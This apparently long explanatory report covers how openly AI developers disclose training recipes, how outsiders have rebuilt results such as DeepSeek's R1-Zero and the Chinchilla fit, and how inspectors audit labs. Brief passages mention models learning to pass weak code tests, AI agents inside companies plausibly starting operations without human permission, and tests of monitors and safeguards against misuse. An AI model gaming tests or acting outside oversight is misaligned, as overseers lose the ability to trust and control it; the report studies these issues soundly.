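- The main text says that the team divided the data into 57 parts to search for repeated passages, but the appendix says 56. The program searched each part separately, so the number affects which repeats it found.
- The page removals in the filter table add up to 216.9 billion. Subtracting them from the starting 252.6 billion leaves 35.7 billion, not the 38.7 billion reported. The percentages in the same table imply that the team started with about 256 billion.
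- The cosine formula gives a final learning rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model, but the report gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The differences between these figures probably have small effects and aren't a reason to distrust the model, but someone with only the report would have to guess which figure was right. Ai2 has published its data-processing code, training code and training logs, which should be enough to resolve most of these discrepancies.

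### Fine-tuning examples, preferences and graders

For fine-tuning, outsiders need the full set of prompts and answers, and who or what wrote the answers. For preference training, they also need the worse answer in each pair and how it was judged worse. Ai2 has published separate collections for each step of Olmo 3's post-training. With only a few samples, like those DeepSeek released, a reader can get an idea of the style but can't count the topics, search for test questions or repeat the training.

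Repeating reinforcement learning requires the tasks, the program or model that grades the attempts, and the settings used to generate those attempts. A brief description of the grader can omit details that affect what the model learns. If the right answer to a mathematics question is 1/2, a strict grader might reject 0.5 and teach the model to prefer fractions. For code, the grader consists of test cases, and a model can learn to write bad programs that pass weak tests.

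Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to general conversation, which usually has no answer key. If another model judges the answers, others need that model and its instructions to repeat the training. A developer may also train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. If the developer doesn't release it, outsiders can see how the final model behaves but can't tell which behaviour the training rewarded.

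Anyone training the model again also needs to know when the developer stopped training. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1, which were only part of one training stage, ran on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU hours, or about $226,000 at $2 an hour.

Olmicro is much less open about post-training. Ai2 reports that after this further training, the largest version scored 77.3% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 35% on the 2026 AIME. But as Park notes, the release includes only the base models, not the post-trained models or the post-training code. Nobody can download the model that earned those scores, although Ai2 has announced that it is "opening the entire training process".

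### Test prompts and contamination checks

The wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples it includes, the number of attempts and the rule for extracting the answer can all change a model's score on the same test questions. A developer can record these details by publishing the test code and the model's individual answers.

Ai2 tested Olmicro and 37 other open models with the same program. Its announcement gives the largest Olmicro an average of 56.5, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a similar model trained on more than twice as many tokens. Park quotes averages of 56.6 and 56.9 from the technical report. The sources don't explain why the figures differ. The discrepancy is at most 0.2 points, but that is as large as the gap between the two models in the announcement.

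A trend line through the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicts the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. Anyone can check this by downloading the five models, running the tests and drawing the line, whereas outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's similar prediction for GPT-4.

To report contamination, a developer should publish its rule for detecting overlaps between the training data and tests, the tests it checked and the number of matches it found. DeepSeek's rule of ten matching words or symbols, for example, can't detect a reworded question. Ai2 has published its checking program, but publishing the training data matters more because outsiders can then search it with a better rule than the developer's.

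### What fully open releases leave out

Other laboratories have published large parts of their training recipes. Ettinger and colleagues count several other model families as fully open, including Marin from Stanford and Apertus from Switzerland, whose developers release material from intermediate stages of training as well as the final weights. Most developers publish nothing like the retrospective in the newest Apertus report.

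*Puro-2B* (2026), a paper about training a small model on a budget of $5,090, lists what several other developers have released:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Public parts of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | About 11 trillion | Data mixture and training settings |
| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | Recipe and the make-up of the data in each phase |
| Instella | 3 billion | Not listed | Weights, data, settings and code |
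| Olmicro | Up to 2.7 billion | Up to 5.27 trillion | Weights, data, code, logs, checkpoints and training states, but only for the base models |

The descriptions in *Puro-2B* are short, so the developers may have released more than it mentions. (The Olmicro row comes from Ai2 and Park.) Still, the descriptions show that "open" covers several different things. A published mixture specifies how much to take from each source, but outsiders can follow it only while those sources are available. They can use a published dataset even if the sources disappear, unless somebody takes the dataset down.

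Developers can't always publish the text they train on. Ai2's crawler collected PDFs without getting around paywalls, but an author who lets everyone read a paper hasn't necessarily allowed others to republish it. Licences can differ from paper to paper, even within one archive. A developer can publish a list of web addresses instead, but some of the pages will have changed or disappeared by the time someone uses it.

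Privacy also limits what developers can release. Ai2 removed 4.9% of its remaining PDFs because they appeared to contain private information. It identified them using two of Google's Gemma models and rules about the type of document, so that a research paper could keep its authors' names but a bank statement would be removed. Publishing the removed documents would expose any private information in them, so Ai2 releases only the cleaned data. As a result, outsiders can't easily check whether the filter removed harmless documents by mistake.

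Reports also often leave out failed experiments. Someone can repeat the final run without them, but can't see how many alternatives the team tried, and that number affects how much weight to give a small improvement. Olmicro does better than most on this. Ai2 is also releasing a set of shorter experiments on the architecture, so others can compare the design choices under matched conditions.

### What two disclosed numbers let a reader check

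Readers can learn a surprising amount about a training run from its size alone. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again. These add up to the six operations per parameter per token in the usual rule of thumb, or

C = 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

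The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, so its answer is usually slightly low. For the larger Olmo 3, 6 × 32 billion × 1,960 tokens a second is about 376 trillion operations a second on each GPU. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 989 trillion in this format, so by this estimate the chips ran at 38% of their maximum speed. Ettinger and colleagues report 41%.

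DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per GPU hour. That is 2.788 million GPU hours, nearly all of it for pre-training. Dividing the training compute by this time gives about 330 trillion operations per second on each chip. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which can do about 989 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of the work. For the claim to be true, the chips must have run at about a third of their 16-bit maximum, or a sixth of their 8-bit maximum, which is ordinary.

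Olmo 3 is a useful comparison because its logs are public, so outsiders can examine its figures in detail. Its pre-training took about 977,000 GPU hours, including crashes, and about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 300 trillion operations a second per GPU. DeepSeek's figure, on chips with the same maximum speed, is only about 10% higher, though the comparison is imprecise because the two models have different architectures and number formats.

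The calculation would have exposed a wildly false claim. Even at full 8-bit speed with no pauses, the training would have taken about 460,000 GPU hours, so any lower figure would have been impossible. N must be the number of parameters used for each token, because putting all 671 billion in the formula would mean that every chip ran at three times its maximum speed.

But the check can't establish that DeepSeek reported the true number of hours, because many other figures would also be plausible, and it can't detect runs that DeepSeek left out. Anyone can confirm N from the weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek's figure for D. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens and reported only half the tokens and half the hours, the check would give the same result.

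The check also requires measured figures. Park notes that the Olmicro technical report calculated its training times by assuming the chips ran at half their maximum speed. Comparing those times with the formula would confirm nothing, because they came from the same kind of calculation.

Dollar figures are even harder to compare. Ai2's $2.75 million for Olmo 3 is the price of 1,024 GPUs for all 56 days, including any idle time, while DeepSeek counted only the GPU hours of its final runs. If developers report GPU hours and chip type, readers can apply their own prices.

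### Four levels of disclosure

How much a developer needs to disclose depends on what outsiders want to do. They need only a few numbers to estimate the cost of training, but nearly everything to repeat it. The evidence they need to judge a claim depends on the claim, so this use doesn't fit neatly between the other two.

| Purpose | What the developer must disclose | Example | What outsiders still can't do |
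|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the cost | Parameters used per token, training tokens, type of chip and GPU hours | DeepSeek-V3 | Tell whether the figures are true or what the training data contained |
| Judge a claim | Evidence for that claim, such as access to the model with the test code, a controlled comparison with the number of runs, or access to the data for a search | R1's test scores | Judge other claims about the same model |
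| Build a similar model | Sources, filters, mixture, tokeniser, architecture and training schedule, plus post-training data and graders if the model has them | SmolLM3's base model, for pre-training | Get the same weights, or be sure why their results differ |
| Rerun the original | The exact data in order, code and software versions, initial values, random seeds, arrangement of chips and a log of every change | Olmicro's base models come close | Rerun any stage whose data or code is missing, such as Olmicro's post-training |

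## How closely outsiders have rebuilt published results

Someone with everything needed for a rerun would probably still get slightly different weights from the original. Most outsiders who have tried to rebuild a published result have had much less to work with. Whether their attempts count as successes depends partly on how much two runs of the same recipe normally differ.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

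Because of rounding, the sum of a list of 16-bit numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. More precise formats reduce the problem but don't remove it. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Around 100 million, the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000.

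A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), lists several other ways chips differ. Some multiply and add in a single step that rounds once, while others take two steps and round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different types of chip, which matters much more than rounding because the runs diverge immediately.

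Bugs and hardware glitches can also silently corrupt a calculation and surface only much later, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe in *OpGuard*, a project involving ByteDance engineers. Outsiders can't repeat a glitch that the developer doesn't know about, or recover web pages that have disappeared since the developer collected them.

### Repeating a run bit for bit

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. This helps developers find bugs but is less useful to outsiders with different equipment. PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for training and running the model. DeepSeek built it partly for debugging and says determinism slows the software only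 slightly.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes answers during training, and a chip may produce a different answer depending on which other requests it is processing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this effect and got identical output from an 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 times in a row. The fix initially cut how much text the system could produce by about 61%, and another team later reduced the loss to about 34%.

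Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. It fixed the order of every addition so that Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors get exactly the same result. It also released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the weights after each step. Anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and compare the fingerprints, and enough volunteers could cover the whole run. If every step matches, the published data alone produced the published weights.

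The method made training 6.8 times slower than standard software on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times slower on six machines. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained on about a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 had used for a similar Olmo model, and Open-1B scores lower on benchmarks. The library that fixes the order of the arithmetic is also proprietary.

People who only want to know whether a training method works don't need this much precision. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports retraining an image generator 24 times with the same seeds, so that only rounding could differ. It concludes that the usual variation between runs comes from intended random choices, such as the initial weights and data order, and not from rounding. Language models may behave differently, but even a small laboratory can control those choices on its own equipment.

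### How much scores vary by chance

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the random seed by comparing ten runs of each of five small models, with different initial weights and data order in each run. In 48 of the 50 runs, the final scores were close to those of other runs at the same size. The other two runs, both of the largest model, had sudden spikes in prediction error and unusual scores. An outsider who trains a model only once could get a similar outlier and wrongly blame the published recipe.

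Two runs with nearly the same score can still answer individual questions differently. Agreement between runs on these questions had a kappa of about 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Someone who matches a published score may therefore not have rebuilt a model that behaves the same way.

The best evidence for a larger model comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.21 points on a test with 10,042 questions to 2.15 points on one with 100, and averaged about 0.7 points over all 14 tests.

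This figure can serve as a yardstick for judging reruns. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Chance alone produces a difference larger than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

only about one time in 20. With σ = 0.7, the threshold is about 1.9 points. If an outsider's score is within 1.9 points of the original, chance could easily explain the difference, though the two models may still not be equally good. A four-point difference probably has some other cause. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the same rule but warns that estimates based on its six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

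The right value of σ depends on the model, the test and the type of training. Averaging several tests cancels out some of the noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. Reinforcement learning can also give consistent results. In *MLToolBench* (2026), σ was between 0.6 and 1.0 for a 35-billion-parameter model, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it at about five points in a different set of reinforcement-learning experiments.

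| Training | σ in points | Difference that chance is unlikely to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, average of several tests | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, typical single test | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, test with 100 questions | 2.15 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning in *MLToolBench* | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in *What Broke & Why* | About 5 | About 14 |

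Wren's makers claimed a six-point gain from putting the easy stories first. One pair of runs would be good evidence for that gain if σ were 0.7, but not if it were 5. The number of runs of each version needed to detect a gain of d points reliably is roughly

n = 16σ²/d².

If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 100 of each, which hardly anyone can afford.

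Developers rarely publish σ, but outsiders can learn something about it from checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models for *Signal and Noise*. The tests whose scores varied most between seeds were mostly those whose scores also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Published checkpoints can therefore help outsiders identify the noisy tests without training anything. But as *What Broke & Why* points out, variation between checkpoints is a different quantity from σ, so outsiders can't simply substitute one for the other.

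Prediction error varies much less than test scores when the same training recipe is repeated. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), three runs of the same recipe on a trillion tokens differed by less than 0.07% in prediction error. For the smaller of the two models tested, scores on one difficult knowledge test varied by roughly three points, or about a tenth of their value.

Testing the same model repeatedly can also produce different scores. The AIME benchmark usually combines the year's two exams, for a total of 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on the 2024 questions varied by up to 15 points when researchers tested the same model 20 times with different random seeds. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

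### Rebuilding R1-Zero

Researchers started trying to rebuild R1-Zero from the January 2025 preprint, months before the journal version added many of the settings. By May there were enough attempts for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project within days of R1's release to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had kept private. Its clearest success was with distillation, which here means training smaller models on R1's answers. DeepSeek had released several models made this way. The Open-R1 team used R1 to write a new set of worked solutions, published them, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that did about as well as DeepSeek's. This confirmed that R1's answers are good training material, but it didn't test whether reinforcement learning had given R1 its abilities, since the answers came from the finished model.

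A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tested the reinforcement learning itself in *DAPO* (2025). R1-Zero is too large for most laboratories to train, but DeepSeek had also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME. The DAPO team started from the same model, and its first version of the published method scored only 30%. It then made five changes, one after another:

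| Version | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Published method, first attempt | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Skip questions on which all attempts are right or all are wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's result | 47% |

The usual penalty for answers that hit the length limit also applied to good reasoning that was merely long. The team at first ignored these answers, then introduced a penalty that grew gradually as answer length rose from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens.

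The change for unlikely tokens loosens a limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. The limit is commonly 1.2 times the old value, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to nearly 1. Unusual approaches therefore tend to disappear, and all the attempts at a question start to look alike. The team raised the limit to 1.28, which kept more variety.

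The original method also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, training did little to discourage long, repetitive text. Giving every token equal weight fixed this. The last and largest improvement came from replacing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which teach it nothing.

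The team also rewrote its mathematics problems to have whole-number answers, which are easier to grade. If the answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. The scores above don't include a comparison for this change, so its effect is unknown.

The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. The team's own changes show only one way to close the gap, so they may not match whatever DeepSeek left out. The recipes differed in at least one respect, since the DAPO team dropped the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, while DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero include one.

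The 20-point rise from the first version to the last exceeds even the 14-point threshold for very noisy reinforcement learning. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at the test, but apparently from a single training run. Most of the individual changes added between one and six points, so chance could explain some of those gains. The three-point lead over DeepSeek could also be due to chance, so the DAPO team is better described as matching DeepSeek's result than beating it, although it needed only half as many training steps.

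### What the base model could already do

DeepSeek had also published the weights of V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave V3-Base 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" while working. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. The "aha moment" DeepSeek highlighted was therefore at least partly present before any reinforcement learning.

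Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula used to train R1-Zero. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than one in a short wrong answer. Training can therefore make wrong answers longer even when the extra length doesn't help. Many researchers had taken R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign of better reasoning, but this flaw may explain part of the increase. The formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Removing both divisions maintained performance and stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer.

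They used this formula to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, which then scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME (13 of 30 questions). Training took 216 GPU hours (27 hours on eight GPUs), compared with 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero.

It could be so cheap partly because the model was already good at mathematics. Base models normally need a prompt that sets out the task, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, compared with 23.8% when given four worked examples as well. With DeepSeek's prompt, it scored almost zero. Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had pre-trained it on questions joined directly to their answers.

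This makes gains on the model hard to interpret. If a team measures the starting score with an unsuitable prompt, the score will rise sharply during training even if the model is mostly adapting to the prompt.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when it was trained with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that training with correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Meta's Llama and Ai2's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the model.

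*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewarding wrong answers also raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, while Llama's barely changed or fell. The study then tested for contamination by giving each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Exact wording is difficult to guess, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of these problems during training. On new problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

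Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to the score it could reach without a special prompt. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's standard prompt and 69.0% with only the question. That 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards, although the studies used different prompts and their numbers aren't directly comparable.

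Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit on probability changes makes the model more confident in what it already tended to do, which helps if those tendencies are good. It also notes that the direct evidence of contamination covers only test sets such as MATH-500.

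*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo 2 in which the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The results still differed sharply depending on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation, which wouldn't require any memorised answers, is that the instruction can bring out skills the model already has, and some of the random updates then strengthen them.

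*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. But it finds agreement that tests released before the model can make almost any reward look useful.

A replication can therefore appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a laboratory applies R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its MATH-500 score rises by 25 points, roughly as expected. The code works, the rewards are correct and the gain is far too large to be chance. The laboratory might reasonably conclude that the method teaches reasoning, although random rewards could have produced most of the same gain. The laboratory can't search the training data for an explanation because Alibaba hasn't released it.

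The laboratory could still check its results by repeating the training with random rewards, trying the method on another family of models, and using a test written after the model's release. DeepSeek's own experiment on the older Qwen2-Math-7B partly did this by including the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model.

DAPO's test questions came from 2024 and might have been in Qwen2.5-32B's training data. That might have raised both the 30% and 50% scores, since both came from that model, but it doesn't easily explain why one version of the method did so much better than the other.

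### A faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

Outsiders have also found an important error without training any models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, is about how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. The team trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters and training tokens at the same rate. It then used this result to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

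The team reached its conclusion in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the final prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Other researchers found this formula particularly useful because it predicts the error for any combination of size and data.

In 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, checked the fit. The paper included a chart with a dot for each model, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, converted it into a file that listed the position and colour of every dot. The position gave the model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its prediction error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five extreme ones with very little data for their size. Fitting the same formula to the remaining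 240 gave quite different constants:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind's constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the ratio used for Chinchilla and the paper's other two methods. The new constants gave about 20, consistent with the rest of the paper.

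The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends somewhat on the amount of training compute, so the clearest comparison uses Chinchilla's, which was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. With that much compute, DeepMind's constants give a best model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The new constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind trained.

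Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The main text gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which changes the formula's data-dependent term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The more precise value was still in the comments of the paper's public source file.

Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that DeepMind's margins of error were implausibly small. DeepMind's paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the number that determines how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. A referee could have spotted this from the text alone.

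The original authors accepted the criticism. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a lead author, Sebastian Borgeaud, explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This changed the scale of the numbers, so the fitting program stopped before reaching the best answer. The same fault affected the repeated fits used to calculate the margins of error. The constants barely moved from their starting values in those fits, so the results looked far more certain than they were.

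By then, other researchers had been using the faulty constants for two years. As examples, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of running costs and carbon emissions, a popular blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch AI's own projects. Some of those results may need revising.

The Chinchilla paper's main advice has held up better than its formula. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced an earlier OpenAI scaling law on two datasets and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to three details: the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up, and whether the optimiser's settings suited each model size. Once they corrected these, their results closely matched Chinchilla's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the original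 guidance after testing how sensitive it was to various changes.

Even the corrected formula is imprecise for larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Which findings outsiders recovered

| Finding | What outsiders had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1's answers can train a good smaller model | R1's weights | Recovered |
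| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning takes Qwen2.5-32B to 47% on the AIME | The method and the base model's weights | Score recovered, with changes to the method |
| DeepSeek's exact recipe for that run | The same | Not recovered |
| Reinforcement learning teaches Qwen models new reasoning skills | Weights but not the training data | Unresolved |
| Model size and data should grow at the same rate | The method and a chart of the results | Recovered in several ways |
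| The constants in Chinchilla's formula | The same chart | Error found and corrected |

Outsiders were most successful at reproducing general findings, because they could fill the gaps in a recipe with their own choices and still see the effect. They could not work out what a particular developer had done. For example, the DAPO team can match DeepSeek's score without learning which settings DeepSeek used, and experiments on Qwen cannot reveal the full list of documents Alibaba trained it on.

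Partial disclosure also makes failures hard to interpret. If the DAPO team had stopped at its first attempt, its 30% result would have looked like evidence against DeepSeek's claim. Most laboratories couldn't have afforded to continue until they learned that the claim was achievable, and a laboratory that gives up at 30% has little reason to publish.

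## Checking claims without publishing the recipe

A developer that won't publish its recipe can still show it to an inspector who promises to keep it private. Wren's makers, for example, could have let one inspector search the children's stories. Outsiders can check some claims without private access, and researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that would replace part of the inspection.

### Questioning the model

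The least a developer can offer is to let a tester send the model prompts and see the responses. The developer keeps the weights, the training data and any filters between the user and the model, and it could change any of these the next day. It also receives the tester's prompts and could train on them unless it agrees not to.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o was too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, so its praise is fairly good evidence. But neither company could tell from these tests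 what data the other had used for training.

### Private models and private documents

The UK AI Security Institute has had far more access to OpenAI's systems than an ordinary user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models without their usual refusals, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. A tester using only the public interface can't tell which layer of protection stopped an attack. With this access, the institute could test the layers separately, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

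A tester who also gets the weights can keep a fixed copy and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's protections, without seeing the training data. DeepSeek's paper on R1 didn't report this measurement.

METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust.

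The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove private information about themselves. Any company, including one with something serious to hide, could also have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

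A reviewer who sees private documents can compare them with what the company tells the public. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was defensible, but the public could not know how close the estimate was to two.

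METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of an internal survey. In an updated version of that review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on private evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

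### Inspectors inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything because some information, including training details, was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic would have no veto over their conclusions.

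METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

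These reviews were about risk and the pace of research, not the accuracy of a training report. But an inspector with an employee's access could search the training data for test questions, compare published GPU hours with the computing records, and ask engineers where the fine-tuning examples came from. These checks would cover most of what readers of the R1 paper have to take on trust.

Lawyers have come closer to auditing training data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect its data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI limited the notes they could take. In a separate suit, the New York Times and other publishers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data on machines the company provided. Their lawyers then reported that OpenAI engineers had accidentally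 erased some of the publishers' work. OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

In a secure room, inspectors can search the training text and leave with their findings but not the data. However, the company chooses which files to provide. If it leaves out a dataset, inspectors may not notice unless they can also see the training logs or question staff.

Companies also have to trust inspectors with their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest rules for the most sensitive information. Even so, METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information.

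| Review | Access | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Each company, for its own tests | Each company, for its own findings |
| UK AI Security Institute at OpenAI, 2025 | Private safeguards and models without refusals | The UK government | OpenAI, for its account of the work |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information | METR's donors | METR, though companies could remove private information |
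| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Extensive private data | METR's donors | METR, though Anthropic could redact private information |
| Authors' representatives at OpenAI, 2024 | Training data on an offline computer | The authors' side | The court, through confidentiality rules |

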